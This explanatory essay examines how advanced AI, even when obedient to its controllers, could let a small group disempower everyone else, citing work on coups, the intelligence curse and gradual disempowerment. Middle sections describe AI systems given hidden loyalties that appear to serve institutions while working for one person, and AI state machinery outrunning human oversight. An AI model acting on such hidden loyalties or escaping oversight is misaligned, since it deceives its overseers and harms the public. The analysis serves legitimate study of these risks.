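# Why People Outside the Ruling Group May Be Harmed by Advanced AI Even When Humans Control It

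## What the claim says and what it assumes

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that a small group uses advanced AI to gain so much power that almost everyone else loses any influence over the decisions that shape their lives. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it extreme when most people are severely disempowered and nobody can contest or reverse the new order. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing problems in *Extreme power concentration*, and knows of only a few dozen people working on it.

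The claim is that most people could come to serious harm even if AI works exactly as its owners intend. The argument starts from the fact that large undertakings have needed many people. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Workers can quit, strike, leak information or refuse orders, so their leaders have to keep them at least broadly willing to cooperate. Leaders with a machine workforce would not need that cooperation.

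Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what those who control it want. The ruling group is the small set of people who decide how to use the most capable AI systems and the forces and firms that run on them. It might be a head of state's inner circle, the executives of a company, or a mix of the two. The majority is everyone else, including well-off people with no say in the group's decisions, such as a surgeon or a landlord.

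Leverage is the ability to impose a loss on the ruling group that it would give something up to avoid. Labour leverage comes from being able to withhold work, skill or taxes. Threat potential comes from being able to revolt, fight, or refuse to enforce orders. A concession is anything the ruling group gives up to keep the majority's cooperation or to avoid revolt, such as wages, services or votes. Goodwill is what the group would give if it had nothing to fear or gain from the majority. The two can look identical from outside. A state pension may be either, which is one reason the conduct of present governments is weak evidence for or against the claim. The power differential is the gap between what one group can make another do or suffer and what the other can do in return.

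### The argument in steps

1. Advanced AI obeys the people who control it.
2. Those people are few.
3. AI can do the work, the fighting and the administration for which rulers used to need large numbers of people.
4. The majority therefore loses its labour leverage and its threat potential.
5. Groups that could impose no cost on those above them have often suffered badly at their hands.
6. So the ruling group may harm the majority, or let it come to harm.

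The argument assumes that AI will obey the people who control it, but does not predict that it will. 80,000 Hours points out that people planning to seize power have a reason not to rely on an AI they suspect of having its own aims, since it might turn on them. Such doubts offer mild protection against a takeover, and the argument sets this protection aside by assuming obedience.

Today's markets give some support to the assumption that only a few people would control advanced AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid programming interfaces,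 according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has gathered in a few companies, "almost by accident". These figures show that there are few candidates for a ruling group, but not that any of them could govern. The firms compete with one another, answer to governments and shareholders, and still depend on thousands of employees.

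Whether AI can do the work is less certain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when all human labour would be automated, the same researchers gave 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests neither date deserves much weight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years if the present exponential trend continues, which he says is not certain. He has a commercial interest in AI. For government, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a case where AI aligned with a dictator's commands performs the key functions of the state, which removes a check on the dictator.

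People outside the ruling group lose their leverage only if AI replaces enough of what they do. Stead and Hobbs, who call the result "human redundancy", list the sources of people's bargaining power: their labour, their market power, their role in the armed forces and the need for their cooperation in governing. AI could erode one of these without eroding another. Partial automation could even increase some people's leverage for a time. 80,000 Hours notes that if a few tasks that only humans can do became the bottleneck for the whole economy, the labour of the people who do them would be worth more than before. People's leverage in any given society therefore depends on how much the ruling group would lose if everyone outside it stopped cooperating.

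Formal rights would not obviously fill the hole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own, since a government that strays loses office, and adds that those in power can restrict the people in return, with AI as an aid. An election removes a leader only if somebody makes the leader go. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes as checks that could survive on paper and stop having much effect. (Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.)

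The remaining premise is that, historically, people without leverage have often fared badly. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The case shows what a small group with unchecked power may do, but it is weaker evidence for this premise than it looks, because the regime still relied on soldiers and cadres and put the population to forced labour in the fields. Groups that the powerful neither needed nor feared are closer parallels.

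### Why obedience does not answer it

Most discussion of catastrophic AI risk concerns AI takeover, which Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. The danger in a takeover comes from systems whose goals differ from people's, whereas the claim here concerns systems that do exactly what some people want. Harm through human misuse can begin with a system "working exactly as intended", as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) put it in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Making AI more obedient would therefore not weaken the argument and might strengthen it, because a reliable system is more useful to whoever controls it.

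The two dangers overlap. 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and the gradual disempowerment that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which all humans may lose influence, works through many of the same mechanisms as the case where all but a few lose it. The first step of the argument would fail if AI systems were trained to follow the law even against their commander's orders, because they would not be obedient in the sense used here. Such systems would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire, provided that the commander could neither retrain them nor rewrite the law.

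### Power over people, power to do things, and income

If a few people gain enormous power, others do not necessarily lose any. The philosopher Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power." "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life.

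Someone can have power over people without wronging them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination, which always has a loser because it requires someone to be dominated. Power to do things doesn't inherently require a loser, since a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients regain their health.

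Bales uses this distinction to criticize a quick argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's power is another's powerlessness, and that humans will therefore lose. The argument is invalid because the systems would gain "power to", while only "power over" comes at someone else's expense. Any hasty version of the claim about human rulers risks the same mistake. Bales mentions human groups that seize power with AI only in passing, so applying his analysis to them is an extension, but the two definitions fit them easily. Obedient AI first gives a ruling group the capacity to build, discover, produce and defend.

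The argument needs a further step to show harm, and Bales describes two possible ones. Acquiring the capacity may deprive others if it takes land, energy or minerals in limited supply. Using the capacity may also hurt them, either by changing the conditions they live in or by helping someone gain power over them.

Bales also asks when an AI system would have reason to dominate people. It would want power over them because their labour is useful or because they are a threat. A weak system could not get that power, and a very strong one would gain little from human labour and face little threat from human anger. Only a system between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have reason to dominate people. If the same holds for a ruling group, one whose AI can do everything would have no use for forced labour and little for a secret police. But Bales observes in a footnote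 that when beings provide no value, their usefulness gives no one a reason to avoid harming them. His point about scarce resources also applies whether or not the people who lose out are useful or dangerous.

People can also be well off without having political power. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". 80,000 Hours accepts that most people might one day live better than today's very richest and still have no political power, "if the powerful chose to allow it". Many people above the lowest incomes already lack a free vote. By 80,000 Hours' figures, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. Even if all the very poor lived in those countries,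 about five billion people would be above that income line with no free vote.

Experts often group the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (repeated rounds of structured expert judgement) with 272 participants, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". A generous payment to every citizen would fix much of the unfair distribution, but it would not change who has the power to stop the payments.

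### Five harms, and how much each would take to show

"Harm" covers outcomes of very different gravity. In rough order of severity:

- Loss of say: the majority no longer influences decisions that shape its life, however comfortable that life is.
- Neglect: the ruling group lets people go without things it could easily supply, such as food, medicine or protection.
- Exploitation: it takes people's labour, or what their labour produces, on terms they cannot refuse.
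- Dispossession: it takes their land, homes, savings or means of living.
- Killing: it has them killed, or knowingly does what will kill them.

The order is rough because neglect can also kill, and a famine may kill more people than a massacre. Not everyone accepts that losing a say in government is a harm in itself. Some philosophers think political power is worth having only for what it prevents, so people under a permanently benevolent dictator would have nothing to complain about. Others think justice requires that people share political power even then.

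Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, in catastrophe arguments generally, support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. Suppose a government came to draw nearly all its revenue from AI companies and cut its spending on schools. That would be evidence of neglect, but very little evidence that the same government would seize people's homes, and even less that it would kill them, since both acts require a motive that indifference does not provide. More severe harms are also not necessarily less likely. If Bales's reasoning about labour carries over, complete automation makes exploitation less likely but removes an obstacle to dispossession.

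The argument's conclusion is only that the ruling group *may* harm the majority. That requires credible premises and nothing that reliably blocks the last step. Showing that harm is likely also requires estimates of how probable each premise is and how often people in a comparable position have been harmed. For illustration, suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to each of four premises, given the ones before it: AI systems obey, few people control them, automation is sufficient, and harm eventually follows. The probability of the whole chain is then about 24%. A person can therefore think every step is probable and the conclusion improbable, and still think it warrants a great deal of worry. 80,000 Hours takes a similar position. It calls extreme concentration of power far from guaranteed, and describes its own reasoning about the specific harms as "more brittle" than the intuition that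 a handful of people should not control the future.

### Four views and what divides them

Writers on the subject differ less about what AI could do than about why rulers treat people decently, and for how long.

One view is that governments serve their citizens largely because citizens work, pay taxes and might rebel, so governments will care for them less as they need them less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this view in *The Intelligence Curse*. A second view is that tyrants have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and that AI removes this need because machines will not refuse. This danger is central to the report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A third view is that a rich and secure elite would still provide for everyone, because doing so would cost it almost nothing and repression would gain it nothing. A fourth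 view is that competition, regulation and broad access will keep power over AI widely spread and prevent any such elite from forming.

The first of these views and the optimistic one about elites disagree about how much past generosity was concession and how much was goodwill. One place to look for evidence is rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work, so their rulers already need the population less than most rulers do. Another is cases of conquest and eviction, where the stronger side sometimes wanted only the land.

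Whether a few people could rule without helpers depends on how completely AI replaces the people who enforce orders. Control is more likely to become that narrow if an early lead in AI grows than if competitors erase it.

The majority has leverage now and could use it to secure guarantees for later, but those guarantees face what political economists call a commitment problem. A promise made under pressure is not credible, because its maker will gain by breaking it once the pressure ends. For example, a legislature that enacts a guaranteed income while workers can still strike will gain by repealing it once they can't.

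## The view that rulers look after people they need

People who believe that rulers look after those they need see schools, wages and even the vote mainly as concessions to the majority. They expect these concessions to shrink once obedient AI supplies what the majority used to supply, even if the rulers become no crueller, because the rulers would no longer need the majority.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in money and affect who stays in power, not "out of the goodness of their heart". One of their examples is the free meals and laundry that technology companies give programmers. The laundry earns a company almost nothing directly, but it helps keep programmers, who are scarce and could easily find work at a rival. Drago and Laine explain schools, roads and fair courts similarly. A government that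 relies on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, and citizens who earn more can bargain harder.

Ben Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, had already applied this reasoning to the vote. He borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more or fear voters less, and argues that industrialization had both effects. Elites feared voters less because their wealth was harder to redistribute. An estate can be divided among its tenants, but a car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also profited from tax-funded schools, so they lost little by granting some of what voters wanted. Elites feared revolt more because cities made it easier for crowds to gather, mass armies put weapons in commoners' hands, and long supply chains made any disorder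 expensive.

Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt those in power, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters. A large class living on welfare payments would have strong reasons to demand radical redistribution. That redistribution would no longer disrupt production or pay for a better workforce.

Garfinkel has limited confidence in the theory because such theories are hard to confirm and this one leaves out culture. He gives at least as much weight to the historical record, in which dictatorship was the normal form of state for about five thousand years and democracy has been common for about two hundred. Based on that record alone, he thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not. But the record is not independent of the theory, because nearly all of those five thousand years came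 before industrialization. They are a good guide to an automated future only if automation undoes whatever industrialization did to support democracy.

### Why earlier machines did not have this effect

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without making workers dispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Anyone who thinks AI will break this pattern needs to explain how AI differs from earlier machines.

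In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) contrasts AI with industrial machines. Those machines took over heavy manual work, which people were never especially good at, and displaced workers moved to jobs that needed more thought. AI competes with people at thinking, and there may be no other kind of work for them to move to. Until now, he argues, capital, skill and labour have always depended on one another. Once owners of capital can buy machines that supply both skill and labour, they have no material interest in whether the population is healthy, educated or content.

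Carvalho concludes that elites would gain by undoing twentieth-century reforms such as mass public education, and would have no reason to fund a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everybody). The second conclusion is more serious because a basic income is the usual answer to the fear of mass unemployment. Carvalho mentions the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's hope for a "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did in the ancient city and citizens devote themselves to higher things. This would require democratic institutions to survive the change. If those institutions depend on people's labour, the loss of jobs that creates the need for a basic income also removes the pressure on elites to pay one.

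Carvalho argues that even feudalism had a safeguard that an automated society would lack. A feudal lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food. He depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, and custom bound him to them. A rich family with enough robots could do without these ties. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays staff and buys food and clothing, and the state taxes it at almost every step. If the family converts the factory to build robots, and the robots farm its land and clean its house, the state has no sales or wages left to tax.

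That last problem looks easier to solve than he suggests. A state can tax land, machines or electricity even if nobody sells anything, as many states already tax houses. It is less clear that the state would still be strong enough to collect from such a family, or would want to.

Privileged people could lose out too. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai, who were among the world's most skilled swordsmen but were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. They soon lost their place in Japanese society. Today's surgeons and lawyers also owe much of their standing to skills that few others have.

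### Three mechanisms and a tail risk

Carvalho describes three mechanisms that could turn lost bargaining power into a catastrophe. He calls them amplifiers.

Economic concentration begins when governments that want growth and fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies use this advantage to buy up suppliers and customers. Other firms dismiss their staff and rebuild their operations around AI, after which the AI companies can raise prices and take most of the gains. They could also cut off a disfavoured firm or a whole country. Carvalho aptly compares this to a labour strike, except that the power to halt an economy by withholding work would belong to whoever owned the machines.

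Carvalho argues that democratic and egalitarian institutions break down when rulers and the people they rule no longer depend on each other. He adds that AI could make people less able or less inclined to protest. He cites research by Beraja and co-authors, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases quell it. He also expects many people to retreat into virtual worlds made to their own taste, but he has much less evidence for this.

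The remaining mechanism is a collapse in human productivity, which could happen partly because people expect AI to replace them. Google DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode performed at the level of the median contestant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of contestants. A school student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If many students decide not to learn, the next cohort of contestants will be weaker, and the same system might beat 95% of them without having improved.

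Of the three, only economic concentration requires advanced AI to stay expensive. Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He accepts that cheap AI would weaken the leading companies, but it would not make anyone's labour valuable again.

In the most extreme version of Carvalho's scenario, most of humanity is destitute and possibly exterminated. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for, but he assigns it no probability and says that AI may well turn out like earlier automation. He contrasts his scenario with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's expectation, in their book *Power and Progress*, that AI will lower many people's wages without ending work. A reader can reject the extermination scenario and still accept much of his reasoning about schools and basic income, because rulers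 can cut a budget far more easily than they can kill a population.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a less apocalyptic argument that is easier to check. They think AI resembles oil more than the steam engine. Oil takes immense capital to extract, few people control it, and it brings in money whether or not the population is doing well. Countries rich in such resources often do worse by their ordinary citizens than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The intelligence curse is the same pattern with AI as the source of income. Powerful actors who adopt AI that can replace labour lose their incentive to invest in people, because it no longer earns them a return, so they stop investing.

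A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs. Parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine agree, but argue that nobody would pay the teacher, because the government would gain nothing from educated workers and parents would have no wages.

Some writers expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs oil workers, soldiers and officials, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. A state that got its income from AI would not need those people or have to make such preparations. Competition would also discourage governments from sharing the income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

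Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets come to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, with taxes on AI companies in place of oil money. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway's people are among the best provided for in the world, so the share of revenue from such sources shows how little a government depends on its citizens' taxes, but not how it treats them.

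Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. They note that Oman's rulers built a welfare state under threat of revolt, but doubt that the majority could force a similar concession from a government with advanced AI. One reason they give amounts to the commitment problem. They add that surveillance could expose nearly every plot early and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. Their position is more moderate than the word "curse" suggests, since it allows that institutions built in advance can sometimes outweigh a government's financial incentives.

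### States that no longer run on their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from money to government as a whole. They argue that people steer institutions in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other goes mostly unnoticed. Institutions need human workers and human judgement to function, so they cannot stray too far from what people will tolerate. It is hard to tell how much this second influence matters because no society has ever been without it.

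The paper's section on states describes three things that citizens contribute. They pay taxes. They serve in the police and army, which also keeps a government from badly mistreating the families its soldiers come from. And they write, interpret and apply the law, using discretion as they do so. AI could replace all three contributions, and could also make the law so intricate that citizens could no longer use it without a machine's help. A government would then lose less by withdrawing civil liberties and have less need to satisfy voters.

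State payments to the unemployed would protect people's income, but they would not restore the balance of power between citizens and the state, and might shift it further toward the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government depends on its citizens when it lives on their taxes, but that this dependence is reversed when citizens live on government payments. The state would then have economic leverage over them.

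All of this could happen while elections continue. In the 80,000 Hours interview, published in 2026, Qureshi objected that groups that spent decades winning the vote would surely be outraged if anyone tried to take it away. Hadshar agreed, and said she does not expect the United States to abolish it. She describes a scenario in which small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies running them. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people get to read. Courts could also remain in place but do less to restrain leaders, since she thinks AI systems might replace many of the government and Supreme Court staff who would otherwise resist a leader's bid for power.

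OpenAI accepted the general point in a 2026 post. It warned that people can be losing power while they still vote for representatives, and cited James Madison's view that "parchment barriers" would not be enough to prevent tyranny.

Hadshar's scenario leaves the majority some leverage over its own income, because the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. But the majority has lost its say in everything else. Her fear that people without wages might starve belongs to a different scenario, in which voting no longer secures even the handouts.

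Kulveit and colleagues disagree with the other writers about who ends up in charge. They observe that debate has centred on a small group of people gaining power, but much of that power could pass to AI systems instead, because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. At the extreme, the state apparatus would pursue its own survival and treat human involvement as a source of error. No group of people would rule, so everyone would be in the majority's position. They think this could happen even if each AI system faithfully carried out its instructions.

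Heads of AI companies have conceded parts of the argument. At a conference in March 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI is upsetting the balance between labour and capital, and said that nobody knows what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). In June, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, listed the balance of power between state and society among five policy areas that need rethinking because of AI. Neither statement is a prediction that rulers will neglect people they do not need. Altman has also promised that OpenAI will resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (Shubham, 2026, *"AI should not concentrate power in a few hands," says Sam Altman*). The promise shows at best goodwill, which this view considers the least dependable reason for the powerful to share anything.

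### An illustration: how much a ruling group would concede

A small sum makes the argument easier to examine. The numbers are invented, and only their relation to one another matters. The most a ruling group would concede to the majority is

loss if people stop working + (chance of revolt × cost of revolt) + goodwill.

A ruling group that would lose 40 from a general strike would concede at most 40 to avoid it. Similarly, it would concede at most 10 to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Anything it gives out of goodwill is in addition to these amounts.

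| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling group's income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss if people stop working | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of revolt × cost of revolt | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 |
| Goodwill | 3 | 30 |
| Most the group would concede | 53 | 60 |
| The same without goodwill | 50 | 30 |

Suppose the majority bargains well enough to get the maximum each time. After AI it receives 60 instead of 53, so a survey of living standards would show a modest improvement. But goodwill accounts for about 6% of what the majority receives before AI and half of what it receives afterwards. Without the ruling group's goodwill, the majority would receive 50 before AI and only 30 afterwards, from a group ten times as rich.

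Even a small drop in goodwill could leave the majority worse off. In both columns, goodwill equals 3% of the ruling group's income. If it fell to 2%, the majority would lose 1 before AI and 10 after AI. The loss of 10 would leave it with 50, less than it had before AI. The majority's income would come to depend on small changes in the ruling group's goodwill.

The sum counts what the ruling group would lose by refusing but not what it would lose by conceding, and Garfinkel expects the loss from conceding the vote to grow. It has no separate entry for votes, which matter in Hadshar's scenario. It also double-counts a little, because a group that had already lost everything in a revolt could not lose another 40 to a strike. Correcting for this takes 4 off the total before AI and almost nothing afterwards. Finally, the sum does not adjust for prices. If a far richer ruling group bid up the price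 of land and energy, 60 might buy less than 53 did.

Some would also dispute the tenfold rise in income. Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink dramatically, partly because families that made everything at home would buy and sell very little. These families could still live in great luxury, so their measured income would be a poor guide to what they could afford to give.

### Where the argument can fail

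In this calculation, the majority's position worsens only if AI replaces nearly all human labour. Suppose a tenth of the ruling group's income of 1,000 still required human labour. A strike would then cost the group 100 instead of 20, and it would concede at most 140, well over twice its maximum before AI.

It is uncertain how long people would stay essential. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. If that is right, workers' leverage would peak shortly before it vanished, and their high wages would look like evidence against the argument until quite late. Drago and Laine similarly expect some people to keep manual jobs until robots improve. According to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,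 do not want full automation, but their preference would not bind OpenAI's competitors or customers.

The revolt entry is just as sensitive. It stays at 10 only because the chance of revolt falls tenfold while the amount at stake rises tenfold. If the chance were 5% instead of 1%, the entry would be 50, and the ruling group would concede up to 100 in total. The argument therefore holds only if AI makes rulers safer at least as fast as it makes them richer.

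The sum also treats the ruling group as one person with one budget. Real elites quarrel, and a faction that needs allies may offer the majority more to win its support. But rivalry can also leave the majority with less, as it does when governments cut basic incomes to keep up with each other. Rivals who need votes or supporters have reason to be generous, while those who compete in weapons or computing power have reason to save money. The majority also has to act together, since one person who stops working does the ruling group no harm. AI could help it do so. Hadshar told Qureshi that many people today each hold a little leverage, and that tools that make it easier to coordinate could leave the majority more powerful than in the past.

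Self-interest may also explain less of governments' present generosity than defenders of this view suppose. Governments spend heavily on people who are too old or ill to work or revolt. Defenders can answer that old people vote and have children who work, and that workers support pensions because they hope to draw one. These answers have some merit, but they explain the spending so easily that it is hardly evidence for either side.

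Carvalho doubts that a moral commitment to equality would restrain the elite. He argues that people feel for one another partly because they share a nation and meet in daily life, and that AI would let the rich live apart to an unprecedented degree. If he is right, goodwill would shrink as the need for workers shrank, so it should not be counted separately, and the 30 in the second column would be too high. But his own comparison with feudalism suggests that the loss of daily contact may matter less than he fears. Feudal lords lived among the people who served them and still forced them to work.

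Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would cost them very little. This is a more direct indication of how limited goodwill can be, but the comparison is inexact because a ruling group would share a country, a language and often relatives with at least part of the majority.

Even sincere goodwill might not survive competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people to lose their positions to others who do not. A ruler who spent a tenth of the budget on people with nothing to offer in return could fall behind one who spent it on more machines. But this pressure would end once a ruling group had defeated all its rivals, and the group could then be as generous as it liked.

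## The view that AI lets a few rule without willing helpers

A ruling group that no longer needed the majority's work would still need people to control the majority. Until now, this has taken many people, any of whom could refuse. Those who fear AI-enabled coups think AI will end this need too. They consider this worse than rulers no longer needing the majority's work, because soldiers and officials who refused to obey have often been the only check left on rulers whom no court or election could stop.

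### Why obedience has to spread

No dictator has ever policed a country alone. An order goes to a minister, then to a general, and eventually to a conscript with a rifle or a clerk with a list of names. Any of them can refuse outright, but it is safer to resist quietly, as when a clerk loses the list or a colonel asks for the order in writing. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion.

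Hume's remark also shows that this protection can be narrow. The sultan had to please his guards, but guards may have little in common with the people they suppress. A ruler's dependence on helpers protects the majority only as far as the helpers share its interests or scruples, or have relatives in it.

Even soldiers who detest a ruler find it hard to abandon him. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can hardly tell whether it will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* calls picking the wrong side "supremely dangerous". So he guesses what his fellow officers will do while they guess about him. Singh finds that coups tend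 to succeed when the plotters can make success look inevitable, which helps explain why they so often head for the radio station. Reviewing the book for *Australian Outlook*, the analyst Mitchell Sutton rates its data highly and notes that the case studies rest mainly on research in Ghana. The evidence about officers' thinking is therefore narrower than the worldwide count of coups.

In an example with invented numbers, the officer expects to lose 100 if he joins a coup that fails, and 25 if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds. If he puts the chance of success at *p*, his expected loss is 100 × (1 − *p*) from joining and 25 × *p* from staying loyal, so joining is the better choice only if *p* is above 80%. His opinion of the ruler doesn't affect this calculation. An army whose officers hate the ruler can therefore obey him for years, then desert him in a day once they see one another leaving.

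The same reasoning applies to soldiers who are told to fire on a crowd. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him and sent the troops anyway, and in June the troops killed at least hundreds of people. Xu went to prison. His refusal achieved very little because too few others refused.

### What machines would change

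In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize and keep control of a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. The AI that existed at the time was far less capable than this. They describe three things that would raise the risk.

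One way a few people could rule without willing helpers is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A ruler has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, whereas a developer could train AI systems to put one person's orders first. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people will press for military and government systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. It is also hard to specify in advance what a law-following system should do, because two authorities may disagree about which orders are legal in a constitutional crisis. A war, or the threat of one, could also cut short the debate about whom these systems should obey.

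AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create them, because AI systems will help build their own successors and whoever controls one generation may be able to shape the next. In 2025, it would have been very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Detection methods will also improve, so the danger depends on whether auditors keep up with the developers they audit.

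The remaining risk is that a few people have exclusive access to the best systems. If everyone had them, rival groups could keep each other in check. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and as AI speeds up AI research. It also expects fewer people within each developer to have access, because dangerous capabilities require tighter restrictions and automated research needs fewer researchers. A handful of executives or officials might then have better strategic advice than all their opponents together. This advice would help them even if their country's army were still entirely human. It would also help them gain the other two advantages, for example by showing a head of state how to argue for loyal military systems.

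The aftermath of a coup matters more to the majority than the coup itself. A new ruler ordinarily owes his position to supporters who could remove him, so he has to keep them content. Forethought points out that AI could replace these supporters. The ruler could then act on his own wishes alone, and the majority's safety would depend on his character.

Forethought argues that this does not require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Singh's account of coordination suggests another reason. Suppose ten equal units hold a capital, and the ruler falls if six of them refuse his orders. If machines replace three units, six of the remaining seven would have to refuse. If machines replace five, the ruler survives even if every human soldier refuses. Long before that point, each commander would see that a refusal could succeed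 only if nearly everybody joined, and would have more reason to keep quiet. The example assumes that the human units only refuse, but they might also fight the machines or cut off their fuel, so the relative strength of the two forces would matter as well as their number.

### Manila, February 1986

Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines for twenty years when he called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986. He ran against Corazon Aquino, the widow of a murdered rival. Two days after the vote, about thirty computer operators walked out of the official count, saying that the published totals did not match their figures. The legislature still declared Marcos the winner.

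On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, broke with Marcos after the government discovered that officers close to Enrile were plotting a coup. The rebels retreated to two military camps in Manila with only a few hundred soldiers, and a quick attack would probably have defeated them. That night the city's archbishop, Cardinal Jaime Sin, asked people over the radio to go to the camps, and hundreds of thousands went.

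The next afternoon Brigadier General Artemio Tadiar led a column of marines in armoured vehicles towards the camps. Civilians, including kneeling nuns, blocked the road. Tadiar threatened to drive through them but then turned back. At dawn on 24 February the air force sent Colonel Antonio Sotelo's helicopter gunships to attack Camp Crame, where the rebels had gathered. Sotelo had already persuaded his pilots to join the rebellion, and they landed inside the camp.

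Later that morning Colonel Braulio Balbas had howitzers and mortars trained on Camp Crame from close range. General Josephus Ramas, who was directing the assault, ordered him to fire. Balbas replied that his men were still positioning the guns. Ramas repeated the order, Balbas went on stalling, and the howitzers never fired. By the following evening much of the armed forces had changed sides, Aquino had taken the oath as president, and Marcos was leaving in an American helicopter.

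Marcos had weapons the rebels could not counter, but he lacked people willing to use them on a crowd or on fellow soldiers. Balbas never openly refused Ramas's orders to fire, but he did not carry them out. An automated gun that obeyed Ramas would have fired at the first order, regardless of which side was winning.

The officers' refusal was only part of what saved the rebels. Marcos forbade his chief of staff on television to attack, though Ramas was giving the opposite order at about the same time, and people still argue over whether Marcos meant it. The United States, which Marcos had relied on for years, also told him to go. Obedient machines would have taken the decision away from Tadiar, Sotelo and Balbas, but they would not have removed the American pressure on Marcos.

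### How often refusal decides the outcome

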